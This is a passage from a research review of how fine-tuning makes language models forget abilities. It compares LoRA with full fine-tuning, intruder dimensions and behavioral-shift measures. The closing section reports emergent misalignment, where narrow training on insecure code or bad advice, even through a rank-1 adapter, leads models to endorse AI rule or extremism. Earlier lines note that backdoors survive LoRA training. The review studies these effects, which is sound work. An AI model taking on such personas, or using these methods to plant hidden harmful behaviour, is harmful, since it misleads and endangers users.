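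Rofin and colleagues propose that the cause is the decline in the learning rate toward the end of pretraining. A high rate keeps plain gradient descent out of very steep regions, where it would overshoot, and cutting the rate to a tenth raises the limit on steepness tenfold. If the model then settles in a steeper region, fine-tuning it at a given rate is like fine-tuning a model in a flatter region at a higher rate.

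Their best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained for a long time at a constant learning rate, which was then lowered. They estimated its steepness from how far small random noise shifted its predictions. The estimate stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after 500 steps of fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

A direct test did not confirm the explanation. Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. The estimated steepness was similar in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different pretraining data interfered. The small models that Springer and colleagues trained also complicate the explanation. Their learning rates all fell to zero, yet the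 models with more pretraining were still more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the declining rate from that of the extra data.

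## Does a low-rank update forget less than a full one?

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method runs at the learning rate that works best for learning the new task. In some experiments, that advantage disappears once researchers also try lower learning rates for full fine-tuning. Rank limits how many directions an update can use in each weight matrix, and therefore how much the model can learn from it. Rank doesn't limit how far the weights move, or keep them from moving in directions that other abilities depend on.

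### Where the claim comes from

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on either programming or math. For each subject, they tried continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and instruction training on a much smaller set of questions and answers. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate for each method. In the results below, the target score is accuracy on short programming problems or grade-school math. The general score is the average on three tests of common sense and school science.

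| Training data | Best target score, full | Best target score, LoRA rank 256 | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Math, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Math, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The target and general scores don't always come from the same checkpoint, so the rows aren't exact matches. LoRA kept much more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any more after training on math. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less. After four passes through the code instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8% on the programming problems and rank 64 scored 41.7%.

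Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the full fine-tuning updates, as the number of directions needed to account for 90% of an update's variance. In continued pretraining on code, this rank was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, even at the earliest checkpoint. The task may not have needed that many directions. The researchers note that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern, and that low-rank solutions may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them.

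### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model that changes less will forget less, so Biderman and colleagues also plotted general scores against target scores throughout training. On the code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. On the math instructions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models whose performance on the new task was more closely matched. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, on six classification tasks, and both methods reached equivalent accuracy. After training on each task, the LoRA model was still better than the fully fine-tuned one at predicting text from the pretraining data.

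In image models, full fine-tuning can cause much more forgetting than LoRA. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and kept 41.2% of the model's original accuracy on a set of everyday images. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting in full fine-tuning, but even the best of the four rates tested kept only 55.0%.

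Biderman and colleagues used only the learning rate that was best for learning. Liu and colleagues searched more widely and got results that favored full fine-tuning, which they attribute mainly to this difference. They ran their search in GPT-2-small on math, code and general instructions, and in Llama-2-7B on math. The Llama-2-7B test used the same math instructions on which Biderman and colleagues had already found a better trade-off for full fine-tuning, so it doesn't overturn their result for code in a 7-billion-parameter model.

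In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot almost equally, with LoRA forgetting slightly less on one test and slightly more on the other. This also suggests that any advantage of LoRA depends on the task and settings. LoRA is a reasonable default for someone who can do only a few training runs, but it doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

Keeping more of the original model can also be undesirable. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular phrase, often survive later training with LoRA, while full fine-tuning is more likely to erase them.

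### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

Matched comparisons are only possible if LoRA can learn the task well enough. Thinking Machines found that this mainly requires an adapter that covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers that hold most of the weights, and has enough capacity for the information in the training data. They tested ranks from 1 to 512, searching separately for the best learning rate at each. Low-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning until they ran out of capacity, and then learned more slowly. In some cases LoRA also did worse with large batches, whatever the rank.

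Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems. If the reward for each attempt carries one bit of information, the run provides only 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights, and rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across nine models and four commercial datasets. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement. Raising the rank stopped helping at about 64. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, compared with the factor of ten that Thinking Machines found. These comparisons measured how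 well each method learned, so they don't show which one forgets less.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for a difference in the weights themselves. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along the direction u. The directions u and v are called singular vectors. The pieces with the largest singular values affect the output most.

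Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, between each of the fine-tuned matrix's ten most influential singular vectors and every singular vector of the original. They called a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its similarity to every original vector fell below a threshold. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced many intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. A LoRA model trained on math at rank 2,048 had none.

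An example shows how a low-rank update can create an intruder. Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has random entries with a typical size of about 0.02. Its total length is about 82, but its largest singular value is only about 2.6. A rank-1 update of length 4 has a single singular value of 4, so it becomes the largest component of the new matrix. A full-rank update of the same length, spread evenly, has 4,096 singular values of about 0.06 each, too small to stand out. A random new direction would also resemble none of the original singular vectors, because its cosine similarity with any given one is typically about 0.02.

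To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank only the most influential one in each matrix after training. In Llama-2-7B trained on math at rank 256, cutting these intruders to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they shrank original singular vectors of similar influence, forgetting increased.

This is good evidence that the intruders did damage, but it doesn't show that they were more harmful than the rest of the update. Shrinking an intruder also makes the update smaller, while shrinking an original vector removes something the model learned in pretraining. A fairer control would shrink other parts of the update by the same amount.

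Intruder dimensions also accumulate when a model learns several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models then lost their earlier abilities faster at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* found that BERT forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but it had also learned less.

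### Separating rank from scale

Changing only the rank setting may also change the size of the update. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and at the first training step each piece is expected to change by the same amount. If α is fixed, dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected first change to the weights is the same at every rank. Biderman and colleagues instead recommend setting α to 2r, because high ranks otherwise learned poorly. The multiplier α/r is then always 2, so at the same learning rate the expected first change is 16 times as large at rank 256 as at rank 16. Experiments that follow this rule therefore vary step size along with rank, unless they lower the learning rate to compensate.

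Holding α fixed can also cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 2r with a fixed α of 8. At the same rank, the models performed equally well on the target tasks, but those trained with the fixed α had more intruders and forgot more. When they varied the learning rate for RoBERTa at rank 8, higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than their full fine-tuning baseline.

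*Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping the rank at 32 and varying the other settings. In the five best runs, the model improved on every test of the target subject and of general abilities. All five runs used a small effective step size (the learning rate times α/r), which was 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ in three runs and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the other two.

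*PaLoRA* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. As in Fisher's model, when an update is scaled down, the damage falls with the square of the scale, while progress falls only in proportion to it.

Tuning the learning rate separately at each rank can also reverse a trend. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied how a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's seemingly unrelated output. When all ranks shared one learning rate, models trained at intermediate ranks picked up the trait most strongly. When each rank used the learning rate that transferred the trait most, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. This comparison doesn't show what happens at equal training loss, but it does show that a low rank can't by itself prevent an unintended change in behavior.

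### How evenly an update uses its rank

Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, point out that adapters don't use their directions evenly. They measure this with effective rank, which equals r when all r singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. An update with two singular values in the ratio 9 to 1 has an effective rank of about 1.4. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a mixture of math, translation and instructions in Hausa, a rank-256 adapter had an effective rank of 145.

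They then added a penalty that encourages the adapter to spread its update more evenly. Lower perplexity is better in both columns:

| Adapter | Perplexity on the training mixture | Perplexity on encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 | 6.10 | 13.62 |
| Rank 128 | 4.61 | 14.20 |
| Rank 512 | 4.38 | 15.53 |
| Rank 256 with penalty | 4.56 | 13.98 |

Without the penalty, higher ranks learned more and forgot more, as in Llama-2-7B. But the rank-256 adapter with the penalty learned slightly more and forgot slightly less than the ordinary rank-128 adapter. Using more directions therefore doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting.

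The penalty may work partly by controlling the size of the update. In a separate comparison at rank 896, capping the update's largest singular value alone lowered perplexity on encyclopedia text from 19.6 to 15.7, nearly as far as a mild penalty did (15.3). Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two effects.

Their results also complicate the intruder explanation. They measured the share of each fine-tuned matrix's total singular value that lay in directions with no close match in the original matrix. It was about 94% after full fine-tuning, 96% after ordinary LoRA and 97% after LoRA with the penalty, even though the penalized adapters caused far less forgetting. This measure covers every direction, while Shuttleworth and colleagues looked mainly at the ten most influential. New directions may therefore cause forgetting mostly when a few of them dominate.

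### Changes to the main directions

Fine-tuning can also rotate the original singular vectors. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) measures this by the angle between the old and new vectors, which is zero if fine-tuning preserves a vector's direction and approaches 90 degrees if fine-tuning replaces that direction. *OPLoRA* (2025) points out that ordinary LoRA does not prevent an update from changing the most influential directions.

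Li and colleagues compared six adapter methods, including PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the weight matrix's most influential singular vectors. They gave each method roughly the same number of trainable weights and tuned its learning rate. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on code, PiSSA scored higher than LoRA on one programming test (40.5% against 37.0%) and slightly lower on another (53.9% against 54.8%). But it raised the loss on encyclopedia text by 0.043, four times as much as LoRA did. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that LoRA and nine of its variants performed within 1% to 2% of each other on new tasks once researchers tuned their learning rates. Methods with similar task scores can therefore differ greatly in how much forgetting they cause.

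Li and colleagues then restored groups of original singular vectors in the trained models. For all six methods, restoring the most influential group reduced forgetting the most on average, sometimes even when restoring another group changed the weights more. After LoRA training, restoring this group lowered math accuracy by only 1 percentage point in a Qwen model but by 27 points in the Llama model, where it undid about half of the forgetting. The directions that matter for general text can therefore also matter for the new task.

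*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead protects the main directions during full fine-tuning, by penalizing changes that connect the 768 most influential input and output directions of each matrix. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math this way averaged 39.2% on math tests, compared with 37.8% under standard fine-tuning. On tests of other abilities, it averaged 53.4%, compared with 52.7% under standard fine-tuning and 54.1% before training. For the Llama model, the gains over standard fine-tuning were only 0.3 points on math and 0.1 points on the other tests.

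The gains may be small partly because a direction's influence is only a rough guide to its sensitivity. In the first attention layer, the most influential 5% of the directions in weight space accounted for about 20% of the squared gradient, a stand-in for curvature. Each was about five times as sensitive as the others on average, but most of the total sensitivity still lay outside the protected group. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead estimates curvature from sample data and penalizes changes to the most sensitive adapter weights. In its tests, ordinary LoRA lost substantial general ability, and the penalty reduced that loss by about 4 percentage points.

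## Which measure of size best predicts forgetting?

Behavioral shift predicts forgetting much better than the update norm, at least in the small network where researchers have compared them most carefully. In language models the link is weaker, and on some datasets larger shifts go with less forgetting. One likely reason is that researchers usually measure the shift on prompts from the new task, while the forgetting happens on other prompts. Measuring the shift on the old tasks avoids this problem, but it comes close to measuring the forgetting itself.

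### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The case for behavioral shift began with a comparison of training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they ran both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and did not penalize drifting from the original model. Stronger models wrote the answers for the supervised math and chemistry runs, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

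As the reinforcement-learning models improved at the new task, their scores on the six general benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models lost general ability as they learned, most of all on the math task, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. Supervised chemistry training showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the robot-control test, reinforcement learning also better preserved the ability to open and close drawers.

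The gap may be smaller than these results suggest. Shenfeld and colleagues used learning rates no lower than 10⁻⁵ in their supervised language-model runs. Lin and colleagues found large losses at half that rate and much smaller ones at 10⁻⁶, so the best supervised trade-offs may require lower rates than Shenfeld and colleagues tried. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) also examines whether reinforcement learning has any practical advantage once researchers tune supervised fine-tuning to preserve old abilities.

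### Comparing the predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they switched to a three-layer network that classifies small images. They first trained it on two tasks together: recognizing items of clothing and identifying whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. For an even digit, the network could answer with any even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally correct. They then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

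They made about 500 measurements for each training method, varying the learning rate and the length of training. For each measure of size, they fitted a single curve to the results from all the methods. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounted for (R²):

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 93% |
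| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 80% |
| Squared-difference distance between output probabilities | 56% |
| Change in activations | 52–55% |
| Weight change, weighted by the old task's sensitivity | 58% |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 58% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

Distance moved in weight space predicted forgetting poorly, since some networks forgot a lot after moving a short distance and others moved a long way without forgetting much. The number of weights that changed did not predict forgetting either. Reinforcement learning seemed to change few weights only because of the 16-bit rounding described earlier. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. Every method also produced full-rank updates, so rank did not distinguish them.

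The 58% for sensitivity-weighted distance is surprisingly low, given that Batra and colleagues predicted 99% of the variation in alignment loss with a similar expression. That expression is accurate only for small updates. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CFA* that reinforcement learning moved the weights of a model that handles images and text outside the reliable range within about 120 steps. KL divergence doesn't require this approximation because researchers can calculate it from the finished model's outputs.

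In the language models, a curve based on forward KL accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop from 96% to noise in their estimates of both KL and accuracy. They don't give comparable figures for weight change in language models, so the evidence for KL's wide margin over the update norm comes from the image classifier.

### Why sampling from the model keeps the shift small

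Two fine-tuned models can be equally accurate but differ in how far their answers have shifted from the original model's. Suppose the original classifier, shown an even digit, gives each of the five even answers a probability of 12% and each of the five odd answers 8%. After fine-tuning, one model gives each even answer 19.8%, and another gives 95% to "0" and 1% to each of the other even answers. Both give each odd answer 0.2%, so both are right 99% of the time. But the forward KL divergence from the original is 1.18 nats for the first model and 2.42 for the second.

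Ordinary supervised labels can push a model toward the second solution. In one set of runs, Shenfeld and colleagues labeled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1". In another, they considered only answer probabilities that always give a correct answer, found the ones closest to the original model's for each image, and sampled the training labels from them. Models fine-tuned on these sampled labels forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the answers a model learns to give matter more for forgetting than the training algorithm. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly found less forgetting after training on such answers.

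Reinforcement learning comes close to the specially built labels without anyone calculating them, because it trains on the model's own answers. If training only discarded the wrong answers, the correct ones would keep their original proportions relative to each other. In the example above, each even answer would go from 12% to 20% (12/60). Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all always-correct distributions, this one is closest to the original model by reverse KL. They also prove that repeating the process leads to the closest always-correct model, provided the set of possible models has a simple enough shape. Neural networks generally don't meet that condition. Real training also reinforces common correct answers more often than rare ones, so their proportions can change.

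The same proof shows how far the closest solution is from the original model. If the original model answers correctly with probability p, the smallest possible reverse KL for an always-correct model is −ln p, which is 0.51 nats when p is 60% and 4.6 nats when p is 1%. Reinforcement learning should therefore stay close to the original model only on tasks that model can already do some of the time.

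Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning by lowering the probability of wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of sampling from the model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers produced behavior much like that of full reinforcement learning, while training on both good and bad answers from other sources produced behavior like that of supervised fine-tuning. The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to come from sampling from the model.

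The samples may also need to be recent. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, tried training a model on answers that it had written before fine-tuning, and on a mixture that was mostly answers saved at ten points during an earlier training run. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

| Training method | Competition math | Science test not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.1% | 66.9% |
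| Supervised, answers from a larger model | 62.4% | 42.3% |
| Supervised, answers from the original model | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Supervised, mostly answers saved during training | 62.8% | 65.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 63.5% | 66.7% |

Training the model on answers it had generated before fine-tuning still lowered its science test score by 15.5 points. The mixture preserved nearly as much ability as reinforcement learning did, without using a reward.

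Two theoretical papers give other reasons why supervised answers can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simple classifier, that correct examples can still disrupt earlier predictions when the model also learns their style. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that produces an old kind of output with probability β and a new kind the rest of the time. If the two kinds don't overlap and the training data contains only the new kind, the supervised loss is

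ln[1/(1 − β)] + a term that does not depend on β

This always falls as β falls, so training drives the old behavior to zero even if the model had learned it perfectly. They find that reinforcement learning preserves the old behavior, but the target they use for it explicitly includes that behavior. The model also has no prompts to indicate which kind of output to produce. A real language model can use prompts to avoid this conflict when those for the old and new tasks are clearly different.

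### Does the result hold elsewhere?

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern across training methods. Models forgot more when trained with methods that shifted their outputs further on the new task's prompts. *Retaining by Doing* found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across all its models, methods and datasets, which means a linear fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. A larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting, although the paper estimated each value from only 100 examples.

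Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the claim on models learning new facts from documents. One dataset consisted of 5,000 invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew, and the other of biomedical texts. For each combination of model and dataset, they calculated the correlation between KL per token on the training text and the loss of two general abilities:

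| Model | Training text | Instruction-following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations for biomedical text are negative, meaning that models with larger shifts tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, and none reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, which for six runs is about 0.81 in either direction. The biomedical runs also differed less in how much they forgot, which leaves less for any measure to predict. These results don't replicate the strong relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found, but there are too few runs to show that it is absent.

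Padmanabhan and colleagues also found, across seven tests, that the abilities that had improved most during a model's earlier instruction training were the ones that later fine-tuning on the news stories damaged most. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. In the Llama model, instruction training had raised the instruction-following score from 15.6% to 85.3%, and standard fine-tuning on the news stories cut it to 68.1%. The model's score on graduate-level science hardly changed at either stage. A single measure of size, such as KL, can indicate that a model has moved a long way, but it can't identify which abilities are fragile.

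In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterexample. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL divergence from the original than the supervised model, yet it kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (units within the attention layers) that the original model relied on for the science questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model. The experiment covers only one model and one task, and it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods because the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. But it shows that more training can increase the shift in outputs while restoring some of what an earlier stage disrupted.

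### Why KL on the new task can miss damage

In the two-weight model described earlier, raising only w₁ by 1 has the same effect on the output for the fine-tuning input as raising only w₂ by 1, and the two updates have the same norm. But only the first update changes the off-target output, raising it by 1. So in this model, neither the update norm nor the behavioral shift on the new task predicts which update is harmful.

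Kumar and colleagues give a general version of this result. They study anchor prompts, a fixed set of inputs used during training to compare the current model's outputs with the original's. The new task's prompts play the same role when researchers use them to measure behavioral shift. For each direction in which training moves the weights, they divide the curvature of the shift in another ability by the curvature of the shift on the anchors. The largest of these ratios is the transfer coefficient, κ. For small updates, if the shift on the anchors is ε, the shift in the other ability is at most κε.

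Suppose training moves the weights in two directions. The anchors have curvatures of 2 and 0.01 in these directions, and the other ability has curvatures of 1 and 4. The ratios of the other ability's curvature to the anchors' are 0.5 and 400, so κ is 400, and a shift of 0.001 on the anchors is compatible with a shift of 0.4 in the other ability. If moving in the second direction doesn't change the anchors' outputs at all, κ is infinite, and no measurement on the anchors can put an upper limit on the damage. In the two-weight model, this happens when w₁ rises and w₂ falls by the same amount.

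Their experiments with vision-language models show that the damage can be selective. After reinforcement learning on questions from medical textbooks, a 2-billion-parameter model answered 99.8% of them correctly, but its score on the worst-affected general benchmark fell by 67%. Across their runs, the average benchmark score stayed roughly flat because science and math scores rose. Reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting in the four text-only models they tested, which may be why earlier studies found so little.

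Even within the training task, gains can obscure losses. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that a model trained on math with reinforcement learning kept improving on some training problems while getting worse at others, which limited its overall progress.

Kumar and colleagues also compared limits on weight movement with limits on changes in behavior, using a small network like the one in *RL's Razor*. They trained it to classify images of clothing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to tell odd digits from even ones, which cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. The best of 12 optimizer changes or restrictions on weight movement preserved an accuracy of only about 50%. Limiting changes in the network's outputs on random inputs preserved 86.4%, nearly as much as replaying real clothing images (86.6%). Unlike the network that Shenfeld and colleagues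 used, this one had no earlier training on digits, so reinforcement learning had no nearby solution to find.

In the vision-language models, anchors made of random tokens also protected general abilities better than a carefully chosen set of real images and text, once there were enough of them. On six further benchmarks, the worst loss was 7.4% with random anchors and 29.9% with real ones. The real anchors protected text recognition, which they covered, but not diagram understanding, which was missing from the set. But Kumar and colleagues prove that protecting abilities closely related to the new task requires relevant examples, so random anchors aren't enough for those abilities.

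### KL on the old task

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets!*, argue that researchers should measure the shift on the old task's data. They taught vision-language models five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, visual puzzles and financial charts, choosing tasks that the models had probably not seen in pretraining. The table compares average accuracy just after a 4-billion-parameter model learned each task with its average accuracy at the end of the sequence:

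| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO, a variant) | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot a lot, though less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. This much forgetting is consistent with the −ln p formula, because the tasks were hard for the original model and learning them required a larger shift. Penalizing KL on the current task did not consistently improve final accuracy.

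Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how much the average score on an old task can change:

change in score ≤ B√(HD/2)

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average forward KL per token, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's answers. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0002 limits the change to 14 percentage points. At a D of 0.01, the limit is 100 points, which any change would satisfy. Khan and colleagues prove a similar limit using reverse KL on the test prompts. Both limits are consistent with the result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues, because they allow a large loss after a large shift but don't require one.

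*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that if the old model had learned the old task perfectly, forgetting equals the forward KL on that task. Forgetting here means the increase in the loss used to train language models. The loss on a question is −Σ p(y) ln π(y), where p(y) is how often each answer is correct and π(y) is the model's probability for it, and a model has learned the task perfectly when its probabilities match p. In the earlier two-answer example, the probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, a divergence of 0.23 nats. If the true frequencies are 90% and 10%, the loss also rises by 0.23. But KL on an old task measures harm only to the extent that the old model was right. If the true frequencies are 60% and 40%, the same shift lowers the loss by 0.31.

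Experiments support the idea that keeping this divergence low prevents forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a 2-million-parameter model on four digit-manipulation tasks in sequence. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When the model also trained on examples it had generated before starting each new task, it learned the new task and retained the old ones.

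### Is this still Fisher's prediction?

In Fisher's argument, a mutation's size can be measured without knowing whether the mutation is harmful, and the chance of harm is derived from its random direction. KL on the old task isn't independent of harm in this way. For an ability the model has learned well, a large shift on the old task is nearly the same thing as forgetting, so using the shift to explain the forgetting is nearly circular.

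KL on the new task is measured separately from the damage, so the claim that it predicts forgetting could turn out to be false. This claim differs from Fisher's because it doesn't depend on random directions or on the number of traits. Its best support comes from differences between equally correct ways of doing the new task. The labels that caused the least forgetting did so because researchers chose them to stay close to the original model's answers, whereas the mutations in Fisher's argument are random.

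For small updates in a fixed direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the update's length. Length is therefore a reasonable guide to KL divergence when comparing scaled versions of one update, but a poor one when comparing updates from different methods or datasets, because those point in different directions.

A fairer test of behavioral shift would measure it on varied prompts from outside both the new task and the benchmarks used to measure forgetting. The success of random anchors suggests that such a measure could predict forgetting well, but Kumar and colleagues used the anchors to restrain training. They did not test how well a shift on the anchors predicts forgetting in models trained without that restraint.

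## How small an update can make a model broadly misaligned?

The update can be very small, if size means the number of parameters trained. Researchers have made a 14-billion-parameter model give harmful answers on many subjects by training one rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, which has at most about 19,000 trainable parameters. This doesn't show that a small change to the weights is enough, because a rank-1 update can have a large norm. The amount of training data also explains little by itself. Training on the same flawed code can make a model broadly misaligned or have no such effect, depending on how the user in the training examples asks for the code.

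### From insecure code to hostile answers

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They reported it in early 2025 and later in *Nature*, under the title *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user makes an ordinary coding request and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. Then they asked the model the eight questions unrelated to code that Drake and Eberstadt later reused, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny. An answer counted as misaligned if the scoring model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

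Drake and Eberstadt give the resulting rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. The rates also depend on the questions. Betley and colleagues wrote and preregistered 48 more questions. In the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper, a referee points out that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these questions about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied with results for GPT-4.1, which were much higher.

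Two control datasets show that training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. In one, the assistant answers the same coding requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant's code is just as insecure, but the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. The second is more informative because the model learns to write the same flawed code. However, training on the second dataset may move the weights less, even with the same amount of data, because a request for insecure code makes the flaws easier to predict.

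Betley and colleagues also tested whether the models had simply stopped refusing harmful requests. They trained other models to comply with such requests, and these behaved very differently from the insecure-code models, which gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Emergent misalignment also appeared without code, in models trained on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but not in models trained on ordinary lists of numbers.

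### One direction in one matrix

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that still produces the effect. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. Models with 14 billion parameters reached misalignment rates of 40% while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. It persisted when Turner, Soligo and colleagues reduced the adapter to rank 1 on a single matrix, although the 40% rate came from larger adapters.

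The largest matrices in the layers of Qwen2.5-14B are 5,120 by 13,824. A rank-1 adapter for one of them has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 trainable parameters, fewer than one for every 700,000 weights in the model.

LoRA's formula shows how so few numbers can affect so many answers. With a rank of 1, the matrix's output for an input x becomes

W′x = Wx + αb(a·x)

The adapter always adds a multiple of the same vector, b, and the product a·x sets that multiple. If b points in a direction that makes answers more harmful, and a·x is similar for most inputs, the adapter makes answers more harmful across subjects. For the change to be narrow, a·x must be large for medical questions and close to zero for everything else.

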